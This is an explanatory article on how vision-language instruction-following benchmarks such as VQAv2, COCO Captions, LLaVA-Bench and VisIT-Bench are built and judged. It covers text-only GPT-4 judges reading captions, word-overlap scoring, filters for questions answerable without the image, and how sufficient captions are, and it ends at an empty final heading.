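# Vision-language instruction-following benchmarks: how they are built, judged and read

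## What these benchmarks test and what they consist of

A vision-language instruction-following benchmark tests AI assistants that take images and text as input and answer in text, known as vision-language models. Each item pairs an image with a request in ordinary language. The model writes a free-form reply, and a judge decides how well the reply does what the user wanted.

The requests in these benchmarks resemble what people type into a chatbot. *VisIT-Bench* (Bitton, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) contains 592 of them. Some are questions, such as how to cook the pancakes in a photograph in a healthier way or whether a wheelchair user could easily get into a particular shop, and others are requests for a poem or a story. Two people can write quite different poems about the same photograph and both do it well, so the designers of such a benchmark can't score poems against an answer key and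 need another way to tell good answers from bad.

### Short answers and generic captions

Earlier tests kept answers short enough for a program to mark. For their visual question answering dataset, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, had crowdworkers write questions about photographs, then asked ten other people to answer each question with "a brief phrase and not a complete sentence". For real photographs, 89.32% of the answers were a single word. A model's answer earns

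$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\ 1\right)$$

where *n* is the number of people, out of the ten, who gave exactly that answer. Three matches bring full credit and two bring two thirds. Before comparing, the program lowercases everything, turns number words into digits and strips punctuation and articles, but it does nothing about synonyms or plurals. The survey *Visual question answering* (2025) gives the case of a model that answers "dog" where the key has "dogs" and may lose the mark. People scored only 83.30% by this measure, and Agrawal and colleagues suspected that exact matching was partly to blame, since two confident people may write "happy" and "joyful" and mean the same thing.

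The short answers were also easy to guess. "Tennis" was right for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", so a model could score fairly well without using the image. To reduce this problem, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, added a second, similar image for which the same question had a different answer, wherever they could find one. The resulting dataset, VQAv2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs and keeps the original marking rule. A model given only the question scored 48.21% on the old test images and 41.40% on the new ones.

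One sample in *VisIT-Bench* shows how far the VQA rule is from judging an assistant. The request asks whether a skier's trousers are the same colour as the shoes. One reply is "no", and the other explains that the trousers are burgundy and the shoes white. Under the VQA rule, "no" would probably earn full credit and the longer reply nothing, because people asked for a brief phrase don't write that exact sentence. GPT-4, the OpenAI language model that served as judge, preferred the longer reply for its detail. Both verdicts are defensible, but they reward different behaviour.

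The other standard test of the period asked for captions. In the dataset that Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) describe in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, the request is always to describe the image. The people who wrote the reference captions had to use at least eight words, cover the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details and give nobody a proper name. But what counts as important depends on what the reader wants to know. Agrawal and colleagues had people answer questions about images. Those who saw only the question scored 40.81%, those who also had a human-written caption scored 57.47% (on a smaller sample of questions), and those who had the image scored 83.30%. The general-purpose captions therefore closed about two fifths of the gap between having only the question and having the image.

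### The jeep and the country song

An item from VisIT-Bench shows the kind of task that replaced short answers and generic captions. The photograph shows a jeep on a street, with a printed cover on its rear spare wheel. The model is asked to write a catchy country-song title based on the advice on that cover. To do this, it has to find the cover, read it, understand that the advice is to run away from one's life, and know roughly what country songs sound like.

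The next part of the item is a caption that a crowdworker wrote just for this request. It describes the jeep, the street and the lowered top, and gives the inscription in full: "Quit your Job, Buy a Ticket, Get a Tan, Fall in Love, Never Return." Bitton and colleagues call this an instruction-conditioned caption, meaning a description that contains what someone who cannot see the image needs to carry out a particular request. A caption written to the COCO rules might have been "A jeep with its top down on a city street", which would be accurate but useless for the song. The crowdworker's caption works for the song but omits the jeep's colour, so it would not be enough for a request about repainting the jeep.

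The last part of the item is a reference answer. GPT-4, given the caption but not the image, proposed "Tan Lines & Ticket Stubs: A Love Story Unbound" and explained that the song is about leaving everything behind and finding love on the road. A person then checked and accepted this answer, making it a human-verified reference, which is a model-written answer that people have judged correct and that other answers are compared with. The announcement by Bitton (2023), *Introducing VisIT-Bench, a New Benchmark for Instruction-Following Vision-Language Models*, lists 678 items, each labelled to show whether GPT-4's answer was right. The paper's 592 items are those whose answers passed the check. A title that passes is one of many acceptable answers.

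### Why counting shared words fails

A cheap way to mark a new title would be to count the words it shares with the reference. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, works like this. It takes every run of one, two, three and four words in the candidate and finds what share of each also occurs in the reference. It then combines the four shares:

$$\text{BLEU-4} = b\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

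Here *p*₁ is the share of single words that match, *p*₂ the share of two-word runs, and so on. The factor *b* penalizes candidates shorter than the reference and equals 1 when the lengths are the same.

When two invented replies to the jeep request are compared with the reference title, ignoring ampersands, the worse one scores much higher. "One-Way Ticket, No Way Back" is a good answer because it uses both the ticket and the advice never to return. But it shares only one word with the reference and no two-word run, so *p*₂ is zero and the whole score is zero. "Dirt Roads & Diesel Smoke: A Love Story Unbound" is a stock country title whose only link to the wheel cover is the word "love". Its last four words happen to match the end of the reference, so the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word runs are 4/8, 3/7, 2/6 and 1/5. Their product is 1/70, and the score is about 0.35.

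Extra references help, up to a point. Chen and colleagues collected one more human caption for each test image and scored it as though a model had written it. It got a BLEU-4 of 0.217 against five reference captions, and 0.471 on a set of images with forty references each. For each image, people were describing the same picture in one sentence, under the same rules. Song titles vary far more than such captions, and writing forty references for every request is impractical. The review *Visual Question Answering* (2016) had already warned that even the VQA rule was unlikely to help once answers ran to several words.

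Word overlap does carry some signal. Bitton and colleagues took pairs of model answers on which all five human raters preferred the same one, and checked how often each automatic measure agreed:

| Measure | What it looks at | Agreement with unanimous raters |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | nothing | 50% expected |
| Length | number of words | 60% |
| ROUGE-L | longest sequence of words in common, gaps allowed | 70% |
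| METEOR | matching words, including synonyms and shared stems | 78% |
| BERTScore | similarity of meaning, as a language model represents it | 80% |
| GPT-4 as judge | the caption, the request and both answers | 93% |

These are the 336 of 690 pairs where one answer was plainly better. Even on these easy cases, ROUGE-L scored only ten points higher than length.

### What the judge receives

The judge in the last row is a text-only judge, a language model that grades answers from a written description and never sees the image. Its standing instructions describe it as an expert in judging whether a response addresses an instruction in the context of an image, and assure it that the description will be detailed enough for an accurate verdict. The rest is a form with slots. Filled in for the jeep, with the two invented titles as the competing answers, it would contain this:

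| Slot | Content |
|---|---|
| Image context | the caption: jeep, street, top down, the full text of the wheel cover |
| Instruction | the request for a country-song title |
| High-quality reference (in one version only) | "Tan Lines & Ticket Stubs: A Love Story Unbound", with its explanation |
| Response A | "One-Way Ticket, No Way Back" |
| Response B | "Dirt Roads & Diesel Smoke: A Love Story Unbound" |

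The form ends with an instruction for GPT-4 to reason step by step and then name the better response. Bitton and colleagues had GPT-4 judge every pair twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, in case it favoured a position. The caption gives GPT-4 enough information to detect that response B ignores the job, the ticket and the tan, but not enough to check a title that mentioned a red jeep.

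Judging is reference-backed if the judge's prompt includes a reference answer, and reference-free otherwise. The two methods agreed with people about equally well, with reference-free judging slightly ahead. VisIT-Bench adopted the reference-free method, which also allowed the reference to be judged as one of the competing answers.

### Why the judge reads a caption

Text-only models graded answers about images because GPT-4, the obvious choice for a machine judge, did not yet accept images from the public. When OpenAI launched it in March 2023, image input remained a research preview. Most open models that accepted images were the ones that needed testing.

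Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, worked around this in April 2023. The paper introduced LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, and two small benchmarks to go with it. The more demanding one, LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild), has 24 images, among them indoor and outdoor scenes, memes, paintings and sketches, and 60 questions. Each image comes with a long description written by hand. Text-only GPT-4 first answers the question from the description, to give a rough upper bound. A second request to GPT-4 then supplies the question, the description and both answers, its own earlier one and the tested model's. GPT-4 marks each from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and explains the marks. (The published score is relative to the marks of GPT-4's own answers.)

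One of the images shows an open refrigerator, and one of the questions is whether it contains strawberry-flavoured yogurt. LLaVA answered yes. Liu and colleagues count this as a mistake, because the fridge holds yogurt and strawberries but no strawberry yogurt, and a judge needs a careful description to catch it. The description places the strawberries in a separate plastic box and identifies two of the three yogurts, but it lists the flavour of the third as unknown, so a judge that took the text strictly could not rule out strawberry.

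VisIT-Bench followed in August 2023 with the same kind of judge and far more requests. Its main change to the judge's evidence was to tie each caption to a single request. A trial on 150 of its items supported that choice, as GPT-4 mostly answered wrongly when given generic machine-written captions instead. The original reason for captions began to disappear weeks later, when OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) system card* (2023), dated 25 September, announced that GPT-4's image analysis was becoming broadly available. In November OpenAI opened image input to developers, which made it practical to use a judge that could see the images. Capable models that accept images are now common, and both benchmarks and the models they ranked are now of historical interest.

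### Five parts and two ways of judging

These benchmarks differ, but they all consist of requests, evidence about the image for the judge to rely on, a standard of comparison, a judge, and a rule that turns verdicts into a score.

| | VQAv2 | COCO Captions | LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) | VisIT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | short questions | always "describe the image" | 60 questions on 24 images | 592 requests of 70 kinds |
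| Evidence for the judge | none beyond the key | none beyond the key | one long description per image | one caption per request |
| Standard of comparison | ten human answers | five or forty human captions | GPT-4's answer from the description | a human-verified reference and rival models' answers |
| Judge | exact matching | word-overlap formulas | text-only GPT-4 | people, or text-only GPT-4 |
| Score | average accuracy | BLEU and similar measures | marks from 1 to 10, made relative | win rate and Elo rating |

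In the two older tests, the human answers serve as both the evidence and the standard, so there is little need to distinguish them. For open-ended requests the two are separate, and either can be flawed when the other is not. For example, a caption can omit a fact, as with the yogurt, even when the reference and the judge are both sound.

A judge can score a single answer, say from 1 to 10, or make a pairwise comparison and choose the better of two answers to the same request. LLaVA-Bench combines these formats by showing GPT-4 two answers and having it score each. VisIT-Bench uses only pairwise comparisons. It reports a model's win rate against the reference, which is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the model's answer to the reference answer. It also reports Elo ratings, which are computed from many pairwise results so that the difference between two models' ratings predicts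 how often one beats the other.

Comparing two answers spares the judge from deciding what a score of 7 means, but it takes more judgements. Six models and a reference make 21 possible pairs for every request, so Bitton and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 combinations of request and pair and collected five human judgements on each. Comparing every answer with one from the same model takes fewer judgements, since six models need only six comparisons per request. Stanford AIMS Lab's *WildVision-Bench* page describes a later set of 500 image-based user requests that uses this method. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can see images, compares each answer with one from an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

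A preference alone also doesn't show whether the preferred answer was good. In one VisIT-Bench case, the caption described a map of the thirteen American colonies with New Hampshire highlighted. One model identified the colony as Virginia and the other as Massachusetts Bay. GPT-4 declined to pick a winner, and the benchmark recorded a tie, as it could have for two equally good answers.

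## Choosing the requests and the images

VisIT-Bench began with a list of 70 things that Bitton and colleagues thought an assistant with access to images ought to be able to do. They called each one an instruction family, meaning a group of test requests that call on the same skill. The families include gardening tips, home renovation, hazard identification, paper folding, anagrams and catchy titles. They don't claim that the list is complete. It reflects what nine researchers considered useful, which may differ a good deal from what people most often ask for.

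Forty-five of the families each have a seed example with an image, a request and a sample answer. The seed for "contextual knowledge of events" is a photograph of Martin Luther King Jr. waving, with a request to explain why he is waving and what happened at the event. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then wrote new requests of the same kind and found the images through Openverse, a search engine for openly licensed media. Each worker first had to pass a qualification test of five to ten sample tasks, and the pay was 18 dollars an hour.

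A seed is a quick way to explain a family, but it probably narrows what people write. A worker who has just seen a famous photograph of a famous man is likely to look for something similar. Such photographs may well be in models' training data, in which case a model can recognize the picture without interpreting the scene. Openverse is also an unlikely place to find the blurry letters or screenshots of error messages that people might show an assistant.

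### Ten items per family

With ten items each, Bitton's 70 families would have made 700 items. The actual total was 678, of which 592 passed the check on the reference answers, or about eight and a half per family. The pass rate was 91.5% for single-image items but only 63.0% for those with several images. These rates imply that about 63 of roughly 100 multi-image items passed, which left the ten multi-image families with about six items each and the others with nearly nine.

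The same effort could have produced seven families of 100. A model's win rate on gardening would then be informative on its own, whereas in a family of ten, one changed verdict moves the score by ten points. But seven families would have left 63 skills untested, and the overall ranking would have depended heavily on which seven the designers picked. Bitton and colleagues chose coverage deliberately and list the small number of examples per family as a limitation. Coverage seems the better choice for ranking general assistants, because a model that fails one gardening request will often fail the next for the same reason. Someone who wants to know whether a model gives good gardening advice needs a different benchmark.

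Another way to get depth is to write many questions about each image. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 33,027 multiple-choice questions on 657 images, about 50 per image. This reduces the number of images needed, but 50 questions about one kitchen are weak evidence of how well a model would answer questions about other kitchens.

### Rewriting old datasets

The remaining 25 families came from existing datasets, with about ten items from each. One is NLVR2, a visual reasoning test in which each item has two images, a sentence about them and a true-or-false answer. Bitton and colleagues kept the images and the aim of the task, but rewrote each item as a chat request with an answer in full sentences. They treated *New Yorker* cartoons, visual analogies and spot-the-difference pairs in much the same way.

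Rewriting examples from older datasets saves work, especially for requests with several images. A crowdworker with a search engine would struggle to find two photographs of the same car park that differ by one car, but a spot-the-difference dataset already contains such pairs. The older datasets also come with answers that somebody has checked.

The drawback is that models may already have been trained on the material. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that merely mentioning a dataset's name in the prompt raised models' accuracy significantly, probably because the models had learned the dataset's patterns, and perhaps some of its test items, during training. VisIT-Bench keeps its complete test set private, which protects the new captions and references but not images and answers that other researchers had already published.

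Benchmarks that reuse older datasets also have the same weaknesses. Random guessing gets half of the NLVR2 verdicts right, however the request is worded. VQAv2 answers are still easy to guess, even after rebalancing. *DatBench* (2026), DatologyAI's cleaned collection of 33 datasets, reports that models could answer over 70% of VQAv2 samples without the image, including a question about the colour of a toilet, where the answer is white.

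### Taxonomies, real users and hard cases

CaptionQA started from a taxonomy of the information that people need from four kinds of image (everyday photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes for robots). GPT-5 drafted lists of this information, and human experts merged and pruned them into 69 subcategories. Three OpenAI models then wrote questions for each combination of image and subcategory. A taxonomy makes gaps easy to spot, but the balance of questions still depends on which questions the models write, and 45% of those on robot scenes fell under perception.

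The way Yang and colleagues checked the questions introduced a subtler bias. GPT-5 was one of the three writers and one of the two checkers. A question went straight into the benchmark if both checkers chose the intended answer, and people repaired or removed the rest. This selection partly explains GPT-5's score of nearly 98% when it could see the images.

Benchmark designers can collect requests from users instead of guessing what they ask. In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) gathered 230,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a free website where people chat with models and vote on their answers, and built a benchmark from 500 of the prompts. To their surprise, most of the questions required reading text in the image. Many were homework problems or questions about diagrams. In VisIT-Bench, by contrast, a few families of requests, such as "ocr math" and "textcaps", are plainly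 about reading text, and each counts for no more than the paper-folding family.

The visitors to one website don't represent everyone who uses an assistant. Chou and colleagues infer from the languages and topics that most of these users live in North America, Europe or East Asia and work in technical fields. The site's setup also affects what they ask. People chatting with a model of their choice brought more code, homework and diagrams, while people comparing two anonymous models asked for more captions, jokes and stories. In the larger chat collection, about 15% of conversations used a picture from the site's own stock, offered through a "random image" button. Before release, Chou and colleagues also used automatic detectors to remove content with human faces. A person is by far the most common object in VisIT-Bench's images, and instruction families such as emotion recognition would be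 hard to fill without faces.

Some designers keep only the requests that current models get wrong. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) describes a benchmark built from questions in online communities. One filter dropped every item with an average score above 0.6, which removed 87.6% of the items remaining at that stage. This leaves room for future models to improve, but a score of 30% on the surviving items doesn't show how often a model fails on ordinary questions.

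Choosing only the items that models fail raises the share of faulty ones. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, ran 12 models on 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks and found 695 that no model ever answered correctly. On inspection, 27.8% of these (about 193) had a wrong reference answer, an ambiguous question or a scoring problem. These faulty items are less than 1% of the full pool, but would make up more than a quarter of a benchmark built only from the items that every model failed.

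Selecting requests that a model failed also biases the benchmark against that model. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each fail 200 of 1,000 requests, and their mistakes are independent. If a designer keeps only the 200 that A failed, A scores 0% on the new benchmark and B scores about 80%. Filtering with several models spreads this penalty among them, but a model that wasn't used in the filtering still has an advantage.

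### Finding requests that need no image

Whatever their source, some requests can be answered from their wording alone. Benchmark builders usually find these by testing a model on each request without its image, then drop the ones it answers correctly.

Yang and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only model. They gave it the question and the answer options, told it that it could not see the image, and required a single letter in reply. They repeated this ten times per question, reshuffling the options each time, and discarded the question if the share of correct answers exceeded a threshold slightly above chance. Shuffling corrects for a model's bias toward a particular letter. With four options, a model that always picks A will be right about a quarter of the time, the same as random guessing.

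A threshold so close to chance also throws out good questions. With a 30% cut-off, four correct answers out of ten would be enough to drop a four-option question, and a model guessing at random gets at least four right about 22% of the time. Repetition helps less when the model is biased towards a particular answer rather than a particular letter, because it will then choose the same option every time and score either ten or zero. These losses matter little for CaptionQA, which estimates that generating and checking 10,000 finished questions costs 40 to 60 dollars in model fees. Losing a fifth of VisIT-Bench's requests would matter much more, because they are handwritten.

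Lucky guesses are rare on open-ended questions, so designers can apply stricter filters. DatBench drops an open-ended question if even one of 27 models answers it correctly without the image. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) first removes yes-or-no and either-or questions, then replaces each image with a white canvas and drops a question if any tested model still answers it correctly. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of memory in long conversations, instead has a text-only judge decide whether the text contains the answer, with instructions to disregard educated guesses. The question about the toilet would pass that filter because its text never mentions white.

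The wording of the blind test also matters. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks without their images, once with a prompt that said the image was missing and asked for a best guess, and once with only the question. Accuracy was lower in most categories with the warning. Without it, models often described details as if they had seen an image, which Asadi and colleagues call a mirage. CaptionQA's filter includes the warning, so it may have let some guessable questions through. It would be safer to run the test both ways and drop any item that can be guessed in either.

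Even a careful blind test misses patterns that a model could learn from the benchmark itself. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, trained a text-only model on four fifths of a test's questions and answers, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every question had been tested. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video, the trained model's blind score was 17.9 points higher than the untrained model's. More than half of that benchmark's counting questions have the answer "2". A family of ten requests is too small to train on, but a designer can list the answers and rewrite some of the requests if, say, eight of the answers are "yes".

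### How many items fail the blind test

Recent measurements range from 3% to 77%, largely because the researchers used different rules and question formats. Besides the studies above, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 4,751 questions with and without images, and *ASTERISM* (2026) reports an audit of questions with several images.

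| Source | Items | What counts as needing no image | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asadi and colleagues | three multiple-choice benchmarks | at least one of three models is right | 74–77% |
| *DatBench* | VQAv2 | enough of 27 models are right, with a limit set by answer format | over 70% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks | five models average above 50%, or above 80% on yes-or-no items | 40.7% |
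| Ahmed and colleagues | 1,935 open-ended questions | at least one of five models is right | 17.5% |
| *ASTERISM* | 32,143 multi-image items | the auditors' verdict that the text suffices | 3.1% |

Much of the result in the top row could be luck. If three models guess at random on a four-option question, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (3/4)³, or 58%. Ahmed and colleagues did this calculation for their own multiple-choice questions and found that their five models had solved 61.0% of them blind, fewer than the 69.9% expected from random guessing. Yuan and colleagues' rule is harder to satisfy by chance because it averages eight answers from each of five models.

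The 17.5% figure is the most useful one for open-ended benchmarks. The share varies widely, from 8% on questions about scanned documents to 17% on text in photographs and 33% on infographics, which often present public facts that a model may already know. The true shares may be higher, because GPT-5.5, one of the five models, returned an empty reply to 79% of the questions when the image was missing.

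Multi-image requests need a further check, because one image may be enough to answer them. In the ASTERISM audit, this was true of 6,434 items (20%), even though the designers had already filtered for such cases. Requests from VisIT-Bench's multi-image families should therefore be tested with no images and then with each image alone.

A benchmark can largely avoid questions that are answerable without the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes a benchmark whose questions a model generated from the images. On its basic questions, accuracy fell by 34 to 61 points when the image was removed, and no sizable group of questions remained solvable.

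These filters mostly depend on a question having a right answer, and a request for a song title has none. A model could easily produce a plausible country title, such as "Dirt Roads & Diesel Smoke", without seeing the jeep. For such requests, the designer can have the judge compare the blind reply with the reference, using the caption as usual, and drop or rewrite the request if the blind reply often wins. VisIT-Bench's collection steps include no blind run of either kind. The nearest evidence is the trial with generic machine-written captions, where GPT-4 still succeeded on 31% of the requests. Some of those requests may have needed only a rough idea of the picture, or no picture at all.

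### Checking a request about a shop

One VisIT-Bench image shows a storefront with two portable wedge ramps, and the request is "Would a disabled wheelchair-bound individual find it easy to go into this store?" The check below treats this example as a candidate that a crowdworker has just submitted. The results for the blind runs are invented.

**Does the request need the image?** Yuan and colleagues have five models answer each request eight times without the image, and they drop a yes-or-no item if more than 80% of the answers are right. If the reference answer is yes and 34 of the 40 blind answers are also yes, the rate is 85% and the request fails. The skill is still worth testing, and a different wording may save the request, such as "What in this picture would help or hinder someone in a wheelchair who wanted to enter the shop?" A blind reply is then correct only if it identifies the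 ramps. A few will do so by luck, because a ramp is a likely guess for such a scene. If 6 of the 40 mention one, the rate is 15%, well under the 50% limit for items that aren't yes-or-no. DatBench's stricter rule would still drop the request. The designer can avoid this by requiring the reply to mention two separate, portable ramps, which a model is less likely to guess.

**Is it clear?** The original wording was unclear because "easy" could mean easy alone or easy with a helper. One person might answer yes because there are ramps, and another no because somebody has to put them in place. The new wording avoids this problem by asking for the evidence instead of a verdict, but it still needs a photograph with only one shop in it. *Vero* (2026), a method for training models in visual reasoning, includes a filter that rejected the question "In what year was the place in this image created?"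 because it was unclear what "the place" referred to.

**Can a judge tell a good answer from a bad one?** The Vero filter also rejected a chart question whose expected answer, 20.76%, was more precise than the chart allowed. The shop request would have the same fault if a good answer had to state whether the ramps were too steep, because their angle can't be determined from an ordinary photograph. The judge should accept a reply that mentions both ramps and any visible obstacle without judging the slope, and should mark down one that describes the entrance as level. A text-only judge can do this only if the caption includes the number and location of the ramps and whether any step remains.

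## Writing captions that can stand in for the image

Text-only judges and text-only models that write reference answers depend entirely on someone else's description of the image. The description is sufficient for a request if a reader with only the text would reach the same answers as a reader with the image. Sufficiency depends on the request, so the 43-word jeep caption would be enough for a song title but not for a repainting job.

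VisIT-Bench's captions come from crowdworkers who saw the image and the request together. Bitton and colleagues asked them to include enough detail for a reader to carry out the request from the caption alone. For the shop with the wedge ramps, this meant describing the ramps and any obstacles a wheelchair user might meet. Another image shows some Skittles and a spoon, and its request concerns particular colours. The crowdworker gave the exact colours, which a general caption could reasonably leave out.

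One detail can reverse the right answer. One request asks whether people have to stop for a bus with a stop sign. The caption says that the sign lies flat against the bus and its lights are off, which suggests that they don't. Both competing answers said that they do, and GPT-4 detected the problem only because the caption included those two facts.

VisIT-Bench has GPT-4 use each caption both to write a reference answer and to judge other models' answers. Judging takes more than the facts needed for one good answer, because the caption must also cover whatever the other models mention. In one item, the caption describes a pizza so charred that most of the toppings are unrecognizable, and the request is to explain what someone means by calling its maker very talented. The caption is enough to recognize the sarcasm. But one model's answer lists pepperoni, onion and mushrooms, which can't be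 checked against the caption, and GPT-4's step-by-step verdict doesn't address them. The crowdworkers' instructions covered what a caption needs for carrying out the request but didn't mention checking other answers.

### The 150-item experiment

To test whether these captions helped, Bitton and colleagues took 150 single-image items and replaced the captions with ones from BLIP-2, a leading image captioner of the time that usually produces one short sentence. GPT-4 answered each request from the caption, and the researchers checked by hand whether the answer fulfilled the request. The answers did so in 31% of cases, against 91% with the instruction-conditioned captions. With 150 items, the 31% has a margin of error of about seven points, so chance can't explain the gap.

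The 91% may not come from the same 150 items. For these figures, the paper refers to its table for the whole dataset, where crowdworkers did the checking and the success rate on single-image items is 91.5%. A fresh count on the 150 items might have been somewhat lower, but it is unlikely to have been close to 31%.

A more serious problem is that the two sets of captions differed in several ways at once. People wrote the good captions after reading the request, while a machine generated the poor ones without the request. The poor captions were also much shorter.

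| Writer | Has not seen the request | Has seen the request |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 31% | not tested |
| Crowdworkers | not tested | 91% |

The experiment covers only two diagonally opposite cells of this table, so we can't tell how much of the 60-point gap comes from the request and how much from the writer.

The captioning model's ability clearly matters. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four sizes of the same vision-language model caption about 39,000 image-based problems, mostly mathematical, with the question in view. A text-only model then answered from the captions. It got 66.1% right with captions from the smallest model, 75.1% with those from the second-largest and 75.3% with those from the largest.

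Caption length matters even more. For the multiple-choice benchmark CaptionQA, Yang and colleagues asked the same models first for a very short caption and then for a detailed one, without showing them the questions. The average length rose from about 20 words to more than 300, and a text-only reader's accuracy rose by 33.8 points. The tests differ too much to subtract one gap from the other, but a gap more than half the size of VisIT-Bench's can evidently appear even when the captioner hasn't seen the request.

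### One captioner, with and without the question

*BLUEX Revisited* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the request. The benchmark has 1,422 multiple-choice questions from the entrance exams of two leading Brazilian universities, and 610 of them include images. GPT-4o captioned every image in Portuguese twice, once from the image alone (the "blind" caption) and once with the question and answer options as well (the "context" caption). Eighteen models then answered the questions as text, with a blind caption, a context caption or no caption in place of the image.

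| Model answering the 610 illustrated questions | No caption | Blind caption | Context caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.683 | 0.729 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.668 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Sabia-3 | 0.616 | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 0.483 | 0.507 | 0.530 |
| Average of all 18 | 0.546 | 0.583 | 0.588 |

Letting the captioner see the question made almost no difference to the scores. GPT-4o scored 1.1 points higher with blind captions, a difference of about seven questions out of 610. The context captions were on average half as long, which may make them easier for small models to use. Of the nine models with at most 14 billion parameters, eight did better with context captions, though the average advantage across the nine was only 1.4 points.

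But this is a weak test of captions, because the questions seldom depend on them. GPT-4o answered 68.3% of the illustrated questions correctly with neither a picture nor a description, and even the better kind of caption added less than five points. On exam questions whose answer options are pictures, context captions raised most models' accuracy by at least ten points over no caption, but that comparison doesn't include blind captions. None of the three conditions included the image itself, so the scores don't show how much information the captions lost.

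### What long general captions lose

CaptionQA measures how much information is lost when a caption replaces the image. A vision-language model first answers multiple-choice questions while looking at the image. It then describes the image without being shown the questions. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, answers the same questions from that description.

Except on yes-or-no questions, Qwen also has the option "Cannot answer from the caption". Yang and colleagues score each question as

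$$s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \\ \frac{1}{K} + 0.05 & \text{if the reader chooses "cannot answer"} \end{cases}$$

where *K* is the number of ordinary options. With four options, declining to answer earns 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 that a random guess earns on average. Suppose two captions each lead to 70 right answers out of 100. If the reader declines the other 30 questions, the caption scores 0.79, and if it gets them wrong, the caption scores 0.70. The rule therefore treats a false detail as worse than a missing one.

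When captions replaced the images, accuracy fell by 9.2 to 16.4 points for the proprietary models and by 11 to 32.4 points for the open models. GPT-5 lost the least. Some of the loss comes from the model that read the captions, Qwen2.5-72B, which Yang and colleagues chose for its speed. It was slightly less accurate than GPT-5 when both read the same captions.

A model can also answer questions about an image well without describing it well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small open model, were 1.1 points apart when they could see the images, but 17.2 points apart when their captions replaced the images.

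One captioning prompt, called "taxonomy-hinted", listed the kinds of information that mattered for the type of image, such as object colours or table headers, and asked the model to cover whichever applied. It was a compromise between asking for detail in general and showing the captioner the actual questions. Its captions were the longest, averaging 650 words, but they were less useful than those from a plain request for a very long description. Accuracy was lower in 23 of 25 categories, and 10.8 points lower on average across all 25. On documents, GPT-5's score dropped from 90.0 to 72.4. According to Yang and colleagues, the models copied the list's format but wrote little under each heading.

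### When the writer needs to see the request

The three studies suggest that a caption writer needs to see the request mainly when the caption must be short or the request depends on something a general description would leave out. Both conditions held in the VisIT-Bench experiment, where single-sentence captions had to support requests about particular details, and the gap was very large. Most BLUEX questions met neither condition, because the blind captions were long and an exam figure usually contains little that is irrelevant to its question. CaptionQA falls in between, with long captions but dozens of questions about each image, and even the best captioners lost about a tenth of the answers. Showing them the questions would presumably recover the answers lost through omission, but it would help less with those lost by misreading the image.

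This is an inference from three quite different tests. None of the three studies ran the experiment that would settle the matter, in which one strong captioner writes captions with and without the request, for photographs whose requests can't be answered without seeing the image.

*GEASS* (Li and Zhang, 2026) offers some evidence that general captions are more likely to leave out smaller objects. Li and Zhang asked two questions about each of a set of COCO photographs, one about the whole scene and one about an object covering less than 5% of the picture. Four vision-language models answered with the image alone, then with the image and their own general caption. The caption raised accuracy by 5.4 to 7.4 points when it mentioned the thing in question, and lowered it by 4.8 to 14.5 points when it didn't. For example, one question was about the colour of the cap on a milk jug, but the caption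 didn't mention the cap. A reader with only the caption would have been worse off than these models, which could still see the image.

A general caption is also more likely to leave out something necessary when a request needs several facts. If the caption has a 90% chance of including any given fact, and the chances are independent, it will be sufficient for 90% of requests that need one fact but only 66% of those that need four. Planning a home renovation from a photograph takes more facts than naming the colour of a wall, so a caption written specifically for the task can help more with the renovation.

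The number of requests per image also affects how captions should be written. When several requests share an image, one long description can serve them all. LLaVA-Bench takes this approach, as does TouchStone, another 2023 benchmark, which uses general-purpose annotations. VisIT-Bench mostly has a different image for every request, so a crowdworker who knows the request can write 43 useful words instead of a 300-word general description.

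### Omissions and errors

A missing fact is easy to notice if the reader can choose "cannot answer". With short captions, CaptionQA's reader chose that option for 74.2% of the questions about spatial relations in everyday photographs and 72.1% of those about text in shopping images. VisIT-Bench's judge had no such option and was told to trust the description, so a gap in the caption could easily lead to a confident but groundless verdict. Reviewers of the reference answers blamed the caption in 4% of all items, but they were checking GPT-4's answers. A caption can contain enough for GPT-4's answer and still omit what the judge needs to assess another answer.

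A factual error is harder to detect because it gives the reader no reason to doubt the caption. Suppose the caption for the shop mentions one ramp instead of two. GPT-4 would write a reference with one ramp, and the judge would mark down any model that counted correctly. Such errors are most likely to show up in the pattern of results. If several unrelated models give the same answer and the judge rejects it every time, or if strong models keep losing to weak ones on one item, somebody should compare the caption with the image.

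### Captions that contain the answer

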